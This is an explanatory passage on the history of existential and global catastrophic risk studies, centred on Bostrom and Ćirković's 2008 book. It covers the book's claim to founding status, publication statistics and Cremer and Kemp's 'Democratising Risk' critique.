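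This helps to explain why two journalists wrote opposite accounts of the same conference. Brooks (2008), in *The end of the world is not nigh*, wrote in *New Scientist* that "we may never have been safer". He had listened to specialists describe shrinking nuclear arsenals, tighter control of smuggling and a nearly complete survey of large asteroids, and he mentioned nanotechnology and AI only briefly, as threats that nobody could quantify. Ronald Bailey, whose travel the institute paid for, gave nanotechnology and AI much more space in *Reason*'s *The End of Humanity*. According to him, the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism accepted that neither could cause human extinction, while nanotechnology and AI could.

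Sandberg (2008) wrote in *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, his summary of the meeting, that practically every disagreement there was about probability. He added that asking people for estimates invites bias, and that they easily confuse how likely a danger is with how much it worries them.

Bostrom nevertheless cited the 19% in his 2013 paper, warning that the respondents might not represent experts in general. He put it beside a figure from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Stern had assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5% over a century, to calculate how much to discount the future. Like Stern's assumption, the 19% is not a measurement, because it summarises guesses.

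### The book in the history of the field

Several writers had already treated the end of humanity as one subject. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) names Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) as the first nonfiction book on it. The philosopher John Leslie followed with *The End of the World* in 1996. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving the next hundred years, and Posner's *Catastrophe* came out in 2004. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) summarises a history by SJ Beard and Rachel Bronson that begins much earlier, with nuclear weapons, and covers 75 years of work by scientists and campaigners. Their guide is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself.

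More institutions devoted to existential and global catastrophic risks were founded after 2008. Baum helped found the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 and later became its director. Rees co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute followed in 2014. All three outlasted the Future of Humanity Institute.

The case for calling the book a founding work rests on how it was made and what followed. Earlier authors had worked alone, whereas Bostrom and Ćirković recruited astronomers, virologists, lawyers and arms-control experts, then brought many of them together in one room. One of the book's first reviewers later built an institute with the book's subject in its name, and the author of its foreword helped to start another. The United States also used the term in law, passing a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022.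 In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) quote the Act's examples, all of which the book covers: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies.

The wider scope has also had defenders. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Book Review* criticised *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, for emphasising only the most extreme catastrophes.

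The case against the book's founding role is that the field's ideas predate it and that the field grew for other reasons. Beard and Torres date the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which considered all the threats together and widened the concern from extinction to the loss of humanity's potential. They cite the 2008 book as an example of sorting risks by cause, which they say Leslie also did. They credit the field's expansion to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its supporters brought money and recruits after 2009. Sundaram and Mani's history of the field discusses Bostrom's 2002 paper and reproduces a diagram from his 2013 one, but does not mention the book.

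Their publication counts are also higher for Bostrom's earlier term. Up to 2024, the database Scopus held 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", while Web of Science held 244 and 76. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because "existential risk" is also used for threats to a company or an industry. Publications rose steeply from about 2010. This fits either account, since the book and the first effective altruist organisations appeared within about a year of each other.

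The book's threshold has not become standard either. The Act describes consequences severe enough to cause systemic failure, destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm civilisation, but doesn't specify a number of deaths. Sundaram and Mani cite researchers who require the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people. That is 80 times the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković thought would clearly qualify.

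The opposing case is stronger on ideas and money. The 2002 paper already contained the concept of existential risk and the first version of the grid, and a collection of essays could not have paid for institutes. The book's contribution was to connect that concept with established work on asteroids, epidemics, insurance and arms control, which gave specialists a reason to take part even if they had no interest in posthuman futures. Some of this might have happened anyway, because Rees and Posner had already written for wide audiences. But neither had assembled a group of contributors, and Baum saw a field emerging when he read this book.

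### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, criticised the foundations of the field in *Democratising Risk*. They call its most influential framework the techno-utopian approach and trace it to transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits), total utilitarianism (the view that we should aim for the largest possible sum of well-being) and longtermism (the view that we should give priority to the very distant future).

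Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three views, yet these views help determine what counts as an existential catastrophe. If humanity's potential lies in a vast posthuman civilisation, a long and contented future without one would count as a catastrophe. As a result, they argue, a small and unrepresentative group decides for everyone which futures are worth protecting. They also accuse the field of neglecting what makes societies vulnerable, and of making drastic measures such as mass surveillance look reasonable by setting them against astronomical stakes. They want researchers to study extinction separately from longtermist ethics and to give the public more say over risks.

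One reply is that the case for preventing extinction does not depend on any of the three commitments. Beard and colleagues cite philosophers who derive a duty to reduce these risks from utilitarianism, social contract theory and other theories. Beard and Torres agree that every mainstream theory seems to condemn causing human extinction, but add that most give it less weight than utilitarians do. The reply therefore justifies the research without settling how much a society should spend on it. It also leaves open how to judge futures in which people survive but never become posthuman.

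A different difficulty with the call for democracy is that the biases Yudkowsky describes distort the public's judgement of risks. These biases are a reason to be careful about asking the public for probabilities, but a much weaker reason to ignore people's views about which futures they want, which is what most concerns Cremer and Kemp.

Parts of the 2008 book are open to their criticism. Its definition of existential risk compares the future with what would otherwise have been possible, so applying it requires some view of how good the future could be. The book arranges its hazard chapters by cause. All 26 contributors were men, and only Ćirković in Belgrade and Dar in Israel worked outside the United States and Britain. The field is still geographically narrow. Authors in those two countries account for 64.8% of the publications that Sundaram and Mani found, and authors in Africa for 1.1%.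 Sundaram and Mani know of no institution in Asia or Africa that focuses explicitly on these risks.

However, the criticism does not apply to much of the book, because the book covers more than extinction. People can agree that 10 million deaths would be a catastrophe without a theory of posthuman life. Posner's case for precautions does not depend on the distant future, because he put such a low value on the loss from extinction. In his chapter on social collapse, Robin Hanson addresses vulnerability by asking how a society's reaction could turn a small disaster into a large one. Caplan warned about world government 13 years before Cremer and Kemp warned about mass surveillance.
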